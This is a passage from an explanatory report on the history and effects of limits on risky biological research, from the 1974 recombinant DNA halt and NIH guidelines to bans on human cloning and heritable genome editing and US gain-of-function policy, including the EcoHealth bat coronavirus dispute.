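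Gilbert and the UCSF group copied natural genes by extracting messenger RNA, the working copy of a gene, from cells that make insulin and using an enzyme to copy it back into DNA. They could also use this method to learn how the body controls its genes. They could work with rat cells in a P3 laboratory but needed a P4 laboratory for human cells.

Genentech paid chemists at the City of Hope medical centre, near Los Angeles, to build the gene from its chemical units instead. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Boyer chose this route partly because he did not want to work in a P4 laboratory. The method had only recently become practical. The first artificial gene had taken 24 researchers nine years, but the chemist Keiichi Itakura had since cut the time to weeks.

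Stern writes that the guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA. This may be too strong, because Singer's definition includes any joined DNA, from any source, that can replicate in a host. But the containment level depended on where the foreign DNA came from and what might be hidden in it. A gene built from purchased chemicals could not carry an unknown monkey or human virus, so Genentech did not need P4 containment, and its scientists did their cloning in a leased warehouse.

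Gilbert's team took its human material to Porton Down, a military research centre in England, for a month in 1978. Ullrich went to a laboratory in France owned by the drug company Eli Lilly, where the containment rules were slightly looser. Both attempts failed because the material became contaminated during travel or the preparations for it. Gilbert's team discovered the problem too late to start again. On 24 August 1978 the Genentech team and its partners got bacteria to make human insulin. Lilly began selling the product in 1983, according to Stern.

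The rules probably helped Genentech win, but they were not the only reason. Stern thinks Ullrich would have been too late even if his experiment had worked, while Gilbert might have finished at about the same time as Genentech. Stern attributes much of the company's success to focusing on a single goal, while the university laboratories also had to train students and answer wider scientific questions.

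The rules displaced the three groups' work in different ways. Ullrich went to France, where the rules were weaker, which comes closest to the usual worry about displacement. Gilbert went abroad to find a laboratory secure enough to comply with the American rules. Genentech changed its method, which removed the hazard that the P4 rule was meant to contain. A regulator should welcome that outcome, although synthetic genes revealed less about how natural genes work.

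### Was it a success?

Many scientists still treat Asilomar as a model, and participants at a fiftieth-anniversary meeting in 2025 issued a statement on mirror life. In *The Ghost of Lysenko*, the biologist Irving Weissman credits the United States with using review committees instead of banning recombinant DNA, after which research prospered. Cook-Deegan also admired the guidelines because they changed as knowledge improved and because even privately funded researchers generally followed them.

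However, the conditions were unusually favourable. Few laboratories had the skills, the inventors of the technique had signed the letter, and everyone knew that a meeting would soon reconsider the halt. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization, a respected body of European scientists, helped shape guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic. The threat of prohibition that Wolinetz described also encouraged cooperation. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later admission that scientists had feared "crippling restrictions" if the public debated their work. Over the next few years, Congress considered 16 bills to regulate the research, but none became law.

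Cook-Deegan doubted that scientists would have been as patient with a permanent restriction, and the race to clone the insulin gene supports his view. Within about two years of the guidelines, two leading groups had gone abroad and a third had found another method, all to pursue this single valuable gene. The 1974 halt is therefore good evidence that a small profession can wait a few months, but much weaker evidence that scientists would give up something valuable permanently.

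Critics also object that the organisers left out military uses. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, regrets the absence of Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons and could have explained how an army might use the new technique. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference. But the Soviet Union was already building Biopreparat, its biological weapons programme, and a voluntary halt by university biologists would not have stopped it.

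The organisers also concentrated on safety and left aside whether people should alter living things, or themselves, in this way. The narrow agenda probably made agreement easier, but it left the ethical question unsettled. In June 1980 leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations in the United States complained to President Jimmy Carter that no government body was dealing with the fundamental ethical questions.

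If Thomas was right that the dangers were imaginary, the effort took time and achieved very little. Ordinary gene splicing turned out to be far safer than many had feared, and decades of work at low containment are strong evidence of that. That work provides much less evidence about the safety of the most dangerous experiments on the 1976 list, such as cloning the genes for lethal toxins, because regulators still restrict them.

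The voluntary halt held up little research, since it covered only two kinds of experiment for seven months, and it gave biologists time to plan weaker bacteria when nobody could measure the risk. The rules that followed are harder to defend, because they made work with human genes difficult for years to guard against a danger that remained hypothetical. According to Fredrickson, who issued those rules as director of the NIH, scientists' public restriction of their own work also set off about five years of angry argument in towns, state legislatures and Congress, and put at risk the freedom that their research depended on.

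### The proposed replacement

The NIH guidelines are still in force, but on 19 August 2026 NIH published a draft policy to replace them and asked for comments by 19 October. The draft covers laboratory research that may endanger human health and involves natural pathogens, toxins, prions, or genetically modified cells, viruses or organisms other than plants, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026). Like the current guidelines, it would apply to privately funded work at institutions that also receive NIH money. It would take effect six months after NIH publishes a final version.

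The draft would define the research it covers by hazard, rather than mainly by technique as the present guidelines do. Passing a natural human virus from animal to animal without splicing any genes can fall outside the present guidelines, but the draft would cover it. The draft would exclude genetically modified plants, as well as plant diseases that do not affect people, although making a plant disease worse was one of the six things the NIH prohibited in 1976.

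Low-risk work would become easier to approve because a single member of a biosafety committee could clear some experiments on the committee's behalf, which the present guidelines forbid (NIH, 2026). Institutions would also have to post their accident reports on a public website, including those on minor incidents that they did not have to send to the NIH.

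## Have the bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing held?

Most rules against producing a cloned or gene-edited child have no end date, unlike the 1974 halt to some recombinant DNA experiments, which the biologists involved expected to resume. Nobody is confirmed to have cloned a human being. The ban on *heritable genome editing*, which means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that later generations inherit, has already failed once. A Chinese scientist's experiments led to the birth of three gene-edited children in 2018 and 2019.

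### Cloning after Dolly

Scientists in Scotland announced in February 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from a cell of an adult ewe. Their method, *somatic cell nuclear transfer*, works like this:

1. A technician removes the nucleus, which holds most of the DNA, from an egg.
2. The technician puts in the nucleus of a body cell from the animal to be copied.
3. An electric pulse makes the egg start dividing as if a sperm had fertilised it.
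4. After several days, the technician transfers the embryo to a surrogate mother.

Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 cloning attempts. In *research cloning*, also called therapeutic cloning, scientists take stem cells from the embryo, which destroys it, instead of transferring it to a womb.

The US Congress has never made human cloning a crime. Politicians agreed that nobody should clone a baby but disagreed about cloning embryos for research. According to The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States*, Republicans generally wanted to ban the creation of cloned embryos for any purpose, while Democrats generally wanted to ban only their transfer to a womb. The House of Representatives passed a total ban by 265 votes to 162 in July 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate never voted on it. A bill to ban only the transfer lost in the House in 2007, by 204 votes to 213.

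Supporters of a total ban objected that banning only the birth of cloned babies would force researchers to destroy or freeze every cloned embryo. The ethicist Gilbert Meilaender said this would create a class of human beings "whose destruction is mandated by law". Supporters also argued that once laboratories were making cloned embryos, nobody could stop someone from secretly transferring one to a womb. The second argument treats research cloning as precursor research, a step towards something forbidden. But scientists have been able to make usable cloned embryos since 2013, and no confirmed birth has followed.

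The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) claimed authority over reproductive cloning in a 1998 letter and warned that it would refuse permission on safety grounds. The letter went only to committees that review research, and the FDA took no further action. By the mid-2010s, seven states banned all human cloning and ten banned only cloning that leads to a birth, while more than half had no cloning law.

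Britain's 1990 law on embryos shows how a technical definition can fail. It defined embryos in terms of fertilisation, but a cloned embryo comes from an unfertilised egg. On 15 November 2001 the High Court ruled that the law did not cover cloned embryos. By 4 December Parliament had banned placing them in a womb, according to Herder's *Banning Bans on New Reproductive and Novel Genetic Technologies*. Canada avoided this problem by basing its definition of a clone on genetic origin, whatever technique was used.

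### Why the United Nations settled for a declaration

France and Germany proposed a treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001. The United States, Costa Rica and many other countries insisted on banning research cloning as well, partly because they thought a narrower treaty would imply approval of it. Britain and other countries that permitted the research would not accept a total ban.

In November 2003 Iran, on behalf of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, proposed postponing the debate on a convention against reproductive cloning. The committee agreed by 80 votes to 79, with 15 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*. Belgium and India supported the delay, while Spain and Uganda spoke against it. A year later diplomats gave up on a treaty and began drafting a non-binding declaration.

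The UN General Assembly adopted its declaration on human cloning in March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions and 36 countries absent, as UN News' *General Assembly approves declaration banning all forms of cloning* (2005) reported. The declaration called on governments to prohibit all human cloning "inasmuch as" it was incompatible with human dignity. A government could read this as a call to ban all cloning because it violates dignity, or to ban only the kinds that do. Britain's ambassador called the text "ambiguous", according to Progress Educational Trust's *UN adopts non-binding human cloning ban*. Bernard Siegel, who campaigned to ban only reproductive cloning, thought the declaration was meant to "mask" the failure to win a worldwide ban on research cloning.

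### Claims of human clones

In December 2002 Clonaid, a company founded by the Raelian religious movement, announced the birth of a cloned girl. It never let independent scientists test the child's DNA. Several fertility doctors also claimed to have started cloned pregnancies, but none produced evidence of a birth.

Cloning a primate is possible but very inefficient. In 2018 scientists in Shanghai announced the first monkeys cloned by the method used to create Dolly the sheep. They had transferred 79 embryos made from fetal cells to 21 surrogates, and two infants survived. Copying a living person would require cells from someone already born, and when the scientists used cells from adult monkeys, 181 embryos produced two live infants, both of which died soon after birth.

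Research cloning had a different history. The South Korean scientist Hwang Woo Suk claimed in 2004 and 2005 to have taken stem cells from cloned human embryos, but he had fabricated the results. Shoukhrat Mitalipov succeeded in 2013 in Oregon, which had no cloning laws. His laboratory had paid women up to $5,000 for their eggs. California forbade such payments, so publicly funded laboratories there could not use the cells.

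By then most researchers no longer needed cloned embryos. In 2006 and 2007 Shinya Yamanaka and others had found how to turn ordinary body cells into *induced pluripotent stem cells*, which can develop into many kinds of tissue, without using eggs or embryos. Limits on federal funding had temporarily slowed American stem cell research, but research cloning declined even where it was legal because the new method was an easier way to make similar cells.

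### The rules on editing embryos

Embryo editing became practical after scientists developed CRISPR-Cas9 in 2012. This tool cuts DNA at a chosen place, and the cell's repair of the cut can disable or change a gene. Doctors use gene editing on patients' blood and liver cells, which do not pass the changes to children. An edit to an early embryo can reach every cell, including those that later become eggs or sperm.

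In March 2015 a group of scientists including Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, urged colleagues not to attempt heritable editing in patients. An international summit that December concluded that going ahead would be irresponsible until scientists had dealt with the safety problems and society broadly agreed. The organisers did not explain how anyone would know when society had agreed. They did not ask scientists to stop editing embryos in the laboratory.

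About 70 countries now prohibit heritable genome editing, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). These countries differ on whether a scientist may edit an embryo without starting a pregnancy.

| Country | Editing an embryo in the laboratory | Starting a pregnancy with it |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Legal under federal law with private money | Unlawful without FDA permission, which the FDA may not consider |
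| Britain | Legal with a licence | A crime |
| China | Allowed under research rules, up to 14 days | A crime since March 2021 |
| Canada | Generally regarded as a crime | A crime |
| Germany | Generally a crime | A crime |

The American ban on heritable genome editing depends on a clause Congress has included in the FDA's annual funding law since December 2015. Normally, a company that wants to test an unapproved treatment on people applies to the FDA and may start 30 days after the agency receives the application, unless the agency objects. The clause bars the FDA from spending money to acknowledge any application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The law treats such an application as never received, so the 30 days never begin and the trial cannot lawfully start.

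Congress has to renew the clause every year. A House subcommittee dropped it in 2019, but the full committee put it back. The House passed a new version for 2027 in June 2026. *Riders on the Storm Part 1* (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026) suggested that the clause might be a step towards tighter restrictions, but the clause's substance is more than ten years old. Congress had not finished the 2027 funding laws by September, so it passed a stopgap that lasts until 11 December, according to Akin's *OMB Reaches For Congress's Purse Strings But December Is Coming*. Stopgaps normally carry over the previous year's conditions.

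A funding clause is easy to pass and repeal, but it also prevents the FDA from telling companies what evidence of safety it would accept. Besides gene editing, the FDA applies the clause to mitochondrial replacement, which combines the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit a disease of the mitochondria, the cell's energy-producing structures. Britain legalised the technique in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight children had been born through it. The American rule did not stop the New York doctor John Zhang, who made an embryo by this method in the United States and had it transferred in Mexico, where a boy was born in 2016.

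### He Jiankui

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. He washed the sperm to remove the virus, fertilised the eggs and injected them with CRISPR-Cas9 to target CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people naturally lack a working copy of the gene and resist infection.

The children had little to gain from the editing, because washing the sperm already protected them from their fathers' infection and people can avoid HIV later in life by ordinary means. The editing was also inaccurate. According to the data He Jiankui presented, one twin had changes in both copies of the gene and the other in only one, and neither had the natural variant he was trying to imitate. There were signs of *mosaicism*, in which some of an embryo's cells carry an edit and others do not.

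Standards issued by China's health ministry in 2003 already prohibited fertility clinics from manipulating the genes of embryos for reproduction, but they carried no specific criminal penalty. Researchers also needed an ethics committee's approval, and a court later found that He Jiankui's team had forged it. The team also sent other people to take the men's blood tests, because the men had HIV and clinics were not allowed to treat patients with it.

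Professional norms also failed to stop He Jiankui. Several scientists in the United States knew of his plans, and some advised him to stop, but none alerted the public or the Chinese authorities before the births. He Jiankui cited a 2017 report by the US National Academies in support of his work, although the report would have allowed trials only for serious diseases, where there was no reasonable alternative, and under strict oversight.

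The twins were born in October 2018. On 25 November the journalist Antonio Regalado revealed the project in *MIT Technology Review* after finding documents in a Chinese clinical trial registry. He Jiankui announced the births in online videos and defended the work days later at a summit in Hong Kong. A third child, from another couple, was born in 2019.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally. It sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, then about $430,000. Two colleagues received lesser sentences. China then made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited or cloned human embryo, with effect from 1 March 2021. The penalty is up to three years in prison in serious cases and up to seven in especially serious ones.

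In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a global moratorium on gene-edited births. They suggested a fixed period of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide for itself following public notice and debate. The moratorium would have allowed laboratory research to continue. Governments never agreed to it.

### The embryo-editing companies

A commercial effort to edit human embryos began in 2025. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley, California, that June, where about 100 people, including scientists and entrepreneurs, discussed using embryo editing to prevent disease and to produce smarter or stronger children. Reports that year identified three start-ups interested in embryo editing: Bootstrap Bio, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. One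 of them, Cathy Tie, then started Origin Genomics.

The International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and other organisations in the field called in May 2025 for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing, though their call has no legal force. Their members develop treatments that edit the cells of existing patients, so a scandal over edited babies could damage their work.

Scientists at Origin's laboratory in New York test gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos that carry disease mutations, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). Tie hopes the results will persuade Congress to drop the FDA clause. Two of the donors, Nicole and Asaf Ezra, also invested in the company. Nicole has a mutation that causes bowel growths that can become cancerous. The couple obtained one embryo without the mutation through IVF, but she miscarried.

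Most couples at risk can test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so medical demand for editing is limited to cases where testing does not find enough suitable embryos. The market for enhancement could be much larger. Tie denies any interest in enhancement, but Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, believes the companies are really in the business of "baby improvement".

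The technology is improving. *Base editing*, a newer form of CRISPR, can change a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands. Teams led by Kathy Niakan at Cambridge and Dietrich Egli at Columbia University used it in human embryos and found less risk of major chromosome damage, Hunt reports. But both teams saw mosaicism and changes to genes they had not targeted. Laurie Zoloth, an ethicist at the University of Chicago, pointed out that testing the technique in a pregnancy would mean creating a pregnancy and a child.

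No company has announced a pregnancy, and nobody has confirmed another gene-edited birth since 2019. The bioethicist Alta Charo fears that clinics will offer heritable genome editing in countries with looser rules. That is plausible, because the editing itself could cost as little as a few thousand dollars, according to an estimate Lucas Harrington made before co-founding Preventive.

### Canada's argument about criminal bans

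Canada's parliament debated whether to make practices such as human cloning crimes before it passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in 2004. The bill set prison terms of up to ten years for prohibited activities, including reproductive and research cloning. The law professor Timothy Caulfield preferred a regulator with a "moratorium list" that it could revise as science changed. Other critics argued that criminal bans would scare scientists away from lawful work, drive them abroad or push the research underground, as bans on abortion had done.

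Herder defended the bill, arguing that a precise ban could reduce the chilling effect because Canadian scientists were already hesitating without clear rules, and because expert inspectors could tell lawful work from unlawful. He answered the prediction that researchers would leave by citing Jose Cibelli, one of the first scientists to try cloning human embryos, who had taken a job in Michigan, where all human cloning was a crime. He saw no evidence that a ban would create more secret projects, since the Raelians were already pursuing cloning when there was no ban.

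Herder was right to ask for evidence, but he had little of his own. Cibelli is one scientist, and another prominent researcher had moved to Britain after President George W. Bush limited federal stem cell funding in 2001. His argument also depended on inspectors and a working licensing system. In 2010 Canada's Supreme Court struck down much of that system but left the criminal bans in place.

The case of He Jiankui supports Herder on secrecy, since he hid his work when Chinese law had no specific crime of implanting an edited embryo. But Canada's ban limits research even without fear or confusion, because it is generally understood to forbid editing embryos whether or not anyone intends a pregnancy. A Canadian scientist who repeated Niakan's study, which used base editing to learn how a gene called NANOG guides early development, would risk prosecution, while a ban only on births from edited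 embryos would allow the work.

### Law, safety or revulsion?

There are at least three possible reasons why so few cloned or edited children have been born. The law may have deterred people, the techniques may have been too unsafe and in too little demand, or moral revulsion may have kept scientists and patients away.

No cloned child is known to have been born, mainly because the technique works poorly, so the laws against human cloning have hardly been tested. Many places had no specific cloning law, and Clonaid's founders felt no revulsion at the idea, yet they never produced a child who could be verified as a clone. The monkey experiments suggest that a human attempt would need scores of eggs and many surrogates, and would probably end in miscarriages and dead infants. Revulsion may have mattered indirectly by keeping skilled scientists and money away from the problem.

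Heritable editing differs from cloning because one small team managed it, and births followed even though the technique was unsafe. The case of Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, is a better test of the law. In 2019 he announced that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness. He had the skills and was willing to defend the idea publicly, but he said he would seek official approval. Russia's health ministry called clinical use premature, and no birth is known to have followed. Official refusal seems to have restrained him when moral criticism had not, although technical problems might also have stopped him.

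Mitochondrial replacement provoked less revulsion than cloning, and doctors could make it work. Babies were born after the procedure in Britain, under licence, and in Mexico, where American rules did not apply. When a technique works and patients want it, a national ban may mainly determine where people use it.

Better evidence could come as embryo editing becomes safer. If clinics begin offering it only in countries without a ban, the law is probably restraining them elsewhere. If they don't offer it even there, weak demand or moral objections would better explain their restraint. Surveys could help to separate those two explanations by asking couples who carry serious mutations whether they would use a safe version and, if not, why. Hunt notes that in a recent survey about embryo research, majorities in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain supported genome editing in embryos. But people who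 accept laboratory research may still oppose births from edited embryos.

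## What did the first limits on gain-of-function research do, from 2011 to 2024?

Virologists and the US government introduced four early limits on gain-of-function research between 2012 and 2024. These limits depended on predicting how an altered virus would behave, whereas the bans on human cloning and heritable genome editing mainly forbid a birth, which is easy to recognise once it has happened.

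| Limit | Research covered | Who had to comply | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary halt | Certain experiments that gave H5N1 avian influenza new properties | Nobody, but influenza researchers agreed to it | About a year, from 2012 to 2013 |
| Funding pause | Work likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | Federal contractors and applicants for new federal money | October 2014 to December 2017 |
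| Review framework | Work likely to enhance any pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Applicants for money from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) | From December 2017 |
| 2024 policy | A wider range of enhanced pathogens, and more dual-use research | Federally funded researchers and their institutions | Due to start in May 2025 |

### The H5N1 experiments

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams reported that they had altered H5N1 so that it could spread through the air between ferrets in neighbouring cages. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Both viruses needed only a few additional mutations, according to Undark's *The Elusive Payoff of Gain-of-Function Research*. H5N1 had infected only about 600 people between 1997 and early 2013, but it was estimated to have killed more than half of them, a figure some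 experts consider too high.

Virologists had disagreed about whether H5N1 could adapt to mammals and still thrive. The experiments were strong evidence that it could, at least in ferrets. The viruses may have become less deadly, since none of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died. Fouchier still called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

Some scientists feared that there could be an accident or that terrorists could use the published results. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, at first wanted the two teams to remove some details from their papers. Early in 2012 it met again and voted to publish both papers in full. The virologist Michael Imperiale, who took part, found the public health case for publication compelling, according to Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate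 Gain-of-Function Work*. Francis Collins, the head of the NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research, argued for publication at the meeting.

### The voluntary halt

In 2012 an international group of influenza researchers agreed to suspend certain H5N1 experiments. The halt lasted a year, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research*. The researchers who stopped included the inventors of the disputed experiments, as in 1974, when biologists halted some recombinant DNA work.

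American officials used the time to write new rules. NSABB's *Recommendations for the Evaluation and Oversight of Proposed Gain-of-Function Research* (2016) describes new laboratory safety guidelines from the NIH and the CDC, and an HHS framework for deciding which H5N1 proposals to fund. HHS issued the framework in February 2013. Kawaoka then got government approval for further H5N1 transmission studies.

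The halt did not settle whether the experiments were worth their risk. It covered only H5N1 influenza, so it did not apply to an H1N1 virus that Kawaoka made after his H5N1 paper. That virus had genes similar to those of the 1918 pandemic strain, could spread between mammals, and was much more harmful than the natural strain.

### The funding pause of 2014

In the summer of 2014, US government laboratories had a series of accidents. Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reports that a mistake at the CDC may have exposed as many as 75 of its scientists to anthrax. Officials also found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in storage. None of the accidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but HHS cited them as its reason for reconsidering such work.

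That July, Marc Lipsitch and about 20 others met in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some wanted a moratorium and others only an assessment of the risks and benefits. Their joint statement focused on the assessment, and hundreds of scientists signed it. Hundreds also signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

On 17 October the government announced a pause and an assessment. According to the text published by HHS, it would release no new money for projects that "may be reasonably anticipated to confer attributes to influenza, MERS, or SARS viruses" that made the viruses more harmful in mammals or more transmissible between mammals through the respiratory route.

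HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) explained how officials would apply these words. The pause covered every influenza virus, including mild seasonal strains. It did not cover computer modelling, work with isolated genes that could not produce an infectious virus, or tests on natural viruses, unless the tests were likely to make a virus more dangerous. The head of a funding agency could exempt research urgently needed for public health or national security.

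Contractors had to stop affected work. The government only asked scientists who already had grants or were privately funded to pause. The difference may have been small in practice, since some researchers described the NIH's letters as "cease-and-desist" orders, according to GBH's *Scientists Fight for Superbug Research as U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014).

Researchers were unsure what the government meant by "reasonably anticipated". Viruses mutate constantly, and the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall thought it was hard to say how much deliberate change should lead a scientist to expect a more dangerous virus. Kawaoka told NPR (2014) that his approved H5N1 studies would stop and that he needed guidance on other projects. Negotiating each case kept the rule flexible, but scientists could not tell from its text where the limit was.

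### How many projects stopped?

Officials first identified 18 projects, which sources describe differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) counts 18 letters to 14 institutions, while Shea (2014), in *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*, describes 18 grants or contracts. The journalist Charles Schmidt refers to 18 laboratories in his 2021 article *Gain-of-Function Research*, probably a looser description of the same group. Discover reports 21 studies. HHS had warned that its total might change as officials looked at individual experiments, so later additions could explain Discover's higher number, though this is a guess.

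Seven of the 18 projects later received exemptions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Pandemics* (2025), which does not give the reasons. That would leave 11 projects under the pause.

Research on MERS shows why officials might have wanted to make exceptions. Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, said the pause had disrupted efforts to develop a small animal for studying the disease. Researchers need animals that fall ill so they can test vaccines and drugs. But adapting a human virus to mice can make it more harmful in a mammal, and the pause then applied even if the adapted virus was no more dangerous to people.

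The pause also delayed work it was not meant to stop. Christopher Brooke, a virologist at the University of Illinois, told Undark that officials held up his grant for a few months even though he worked with a low-risk strain. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to suspend all his laboratory work on seasonal influenza, although he was not proposing to make a new virus.

Officials planned to finish their review in 12 months, but they took 38. The NIH hired Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks and benefits. Gryphon could compare the risks of different experiments but could not calculate their absolute risk, because too much information about laboratory accidents was missing. Its work therefore could not settle Fouchier's dispute with Lipsitch and Inglesby over the size of the risk.

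The NSABB's working group concluded in a May 2016 draft that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. It wanted reviewers to focus on experiments that could produce a virus both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people. It also thought some experiments should not be done, and it urged the government to find ways to oversee privately funded work.

### The review framework of 2017

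The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017 (NIH 2017). HHS replaced it with a review framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight (P3CO). The framework covered work likely to enhance any pathogen that could spread uncontrollably among people and cause widespread illness and death, and it had no list of viruses. It excluded natural pathogens and work to make vaccines.

A proposal went through these steps:

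1. A panel of scientists judged its scientific merit for the NIH.
2. NIH officials decided whether it might create an enhanced pathogen with pandemic potential. If so, they sent it to a committee at HHS.
3. The HHS committee, whose members were anonymous, weighed the risks and benefits and could ask for changes.
4. NIH leaders decided whether to pay for the work.

The committee reviewed only projects that the NIH referred to it. By 2023 it had reviewed three, according to a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald. The earliest two were H5N1 projects by Fouchier and Kawaoka that predated the framework. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright, a long-standing critic of this research, blamed the NIH for failing to refer proposals.

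Another possible explanation is that few proposals qualified, since Imperiale estimated that only about a dozen laboratories in the world did the most worrying kind of work. Virologists also told the New York Times that they had shelved proposals because they feared a long review by the committee. Nobody knows how many, and virologists who dislike the system have a reason to emphasise its drawbacks. But the cases that became public make their reluctance understandable.

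In 2018 Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University proposed the third project, which would test whether certain mutations helped the H7N9 bird flu virus spread. He had found the mutations when the virus passed between ferrets. H7N9 killed roughly 600 people between 2013 and 2017. The committee told him in February 2020 that the project could proceed after a few clarifications. That summer an NIH official told him the agency would not fund it and mentioned the controversy over such research. The NIH said it had needed further reviews and had little time left in the financial year.

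In 2021 the agency paid for a safer version of the experiment, which used a weakened virus in laboratory dishes instead of animals. Sutton found that the mutations changed the virus, but he still does not know whether they make it more transmissible. He has stopped proposing gain-of-function experiments.

Another scientist, who spoke to Undark anonymously, applied in February 2022 to study mutations that were already common in the virus that causes COVID-19. The team planned to use a weakened version of the original virus and argued that it could not compete with the strains then circulating. The NIH still referred the proposal to the committee, which rejected it in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

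The review process may have restricted this research more than the pause did. Officials had exempted seven projects from the pause, but by late 2024 the NIH was funding no studies of enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential, the agency told Undark. The political reaction to COVID-19 was probably a large part of the reason, since the review process allowed such work.

The framework also did not cover privately funded research. Gryphon Scientific estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. HHS was the only department to set up such a review process.

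### Was the Wuhan research covered by the pause?

In 2014 the NIH began funding a study of bat coronaviruses by EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that worked with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The Wuhan scientists made hybrid viruses by giving a bat virus called WIV1 the spike proteins of other bat viruses. Coronaviruses use these proteins to enter cells, so the scientists could use the hybrids to test whether the other viruses might infect people.

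*NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, by the advocacy group U.S. Right to Know, describes how officials decided whether the pause applied. It draws on emails the group obtained through a lawsuit. In May 2016 EcoHealth reported that its partners had already made two hybrid viruses, and it proposed to test them and make others based on the MERS virus.

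EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, argued that the two hybrids fell outside the pause because they were SARS-like viruses and not SARS itself. He added that WIV1 had never been shown to infect people and that earlier research suggested the hybrids would not be more harmful. He promised to stop the work if they turned out to be more harmful.

An NIH official asked more than a dozen colleagues for their views. Linda Lambert, head of the respiratory diseases branch at Fauci's institute, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), agreed that the SARS-like hybrids were "technically not covered by the pause". She saw more potential for gain of function in the MERS experiments but thought Daszak's promise dealt with it. In July the NIH told EcoHealth that the pause did not apply. If a hybrid showed a tenfold increase in growth, EcoHealth had to stop all the experiments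 and report it.

Critics and defenders disagree about what counted as a SARS virus. WIV1 is about 90 per cent genetically similar to the virus that caused the SARS outbreak. NIAID later said the pause had covered all influenza viruses but only two specific coronaviruses. Ebright called this a lie and said the policy was meant to cover the whole group of related viruses. The policy's text mentions only "SARS viruses", which does not settle the matter. But the minutes of a January 2016 meeting, published by NSABB (2016), describe the pause as covering "the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS", so officials were already using the narrow reading four months before they received EcoHealth's report.

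The pause named MERS, so the narrow reading could not exempt the MERS hybrids. The decision on those depended on whether anyone could reasonably expect a more dangerous virus to result, and the officials relied heavily on the applicant's prediction. Daszak's letter cited a recent study by the virologist Ralph Baric's team but omitted its conclusion that viruses like WIV1 could infect people directly and might spread among them to a limited extent.

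Later results cast doubt on the prediction for the SARS-like hybrids. According to summaries obtained by The Intercept and quoted by Schmidt, three hybrids produced 10,000 times as much virus as WIV1 in the lungs of infected mice, and one made the mice lose significant weight. The mice carried human genes, but the results do not show what the hybrids would do in people. U.S. Right to Know reports that EcoHealth apparently did not stop work and report the results immediately, although the NIH's letter required both. The NIH maintained that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework applied to the project.

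The NIH could reasonably argue from the pause's wording that it did not cover the SARS-like hybrids, but excluding them served the pause's purpose poorly, because a hybrid can be dangerous even if its parent virus is not on a list. The officials also had no independent forecast of what the experiments would produce, and they relied on a laboratory in another country to report any unexpected results.

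The NIH suspended EcoHealth's bat virus grant in 2020 under pressure from President Donald Trump. It restarted the grant three years later without the hybrid coronavirus studies, according to Science's *NIH restarts bat virus grant suspended 3 years ago*. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and later barred the organisation and Daszak from federal money for five years.

Investigators have not established whether the COVID-19 pandemic started with an infected animal or a laboratory accident. The viruses in the known hybrid experiments differ too much from SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, to have been its source. Whether the NIH interpreted its own rule correctly does not depend on how the pandemic began.

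### What did the experiments contribute?

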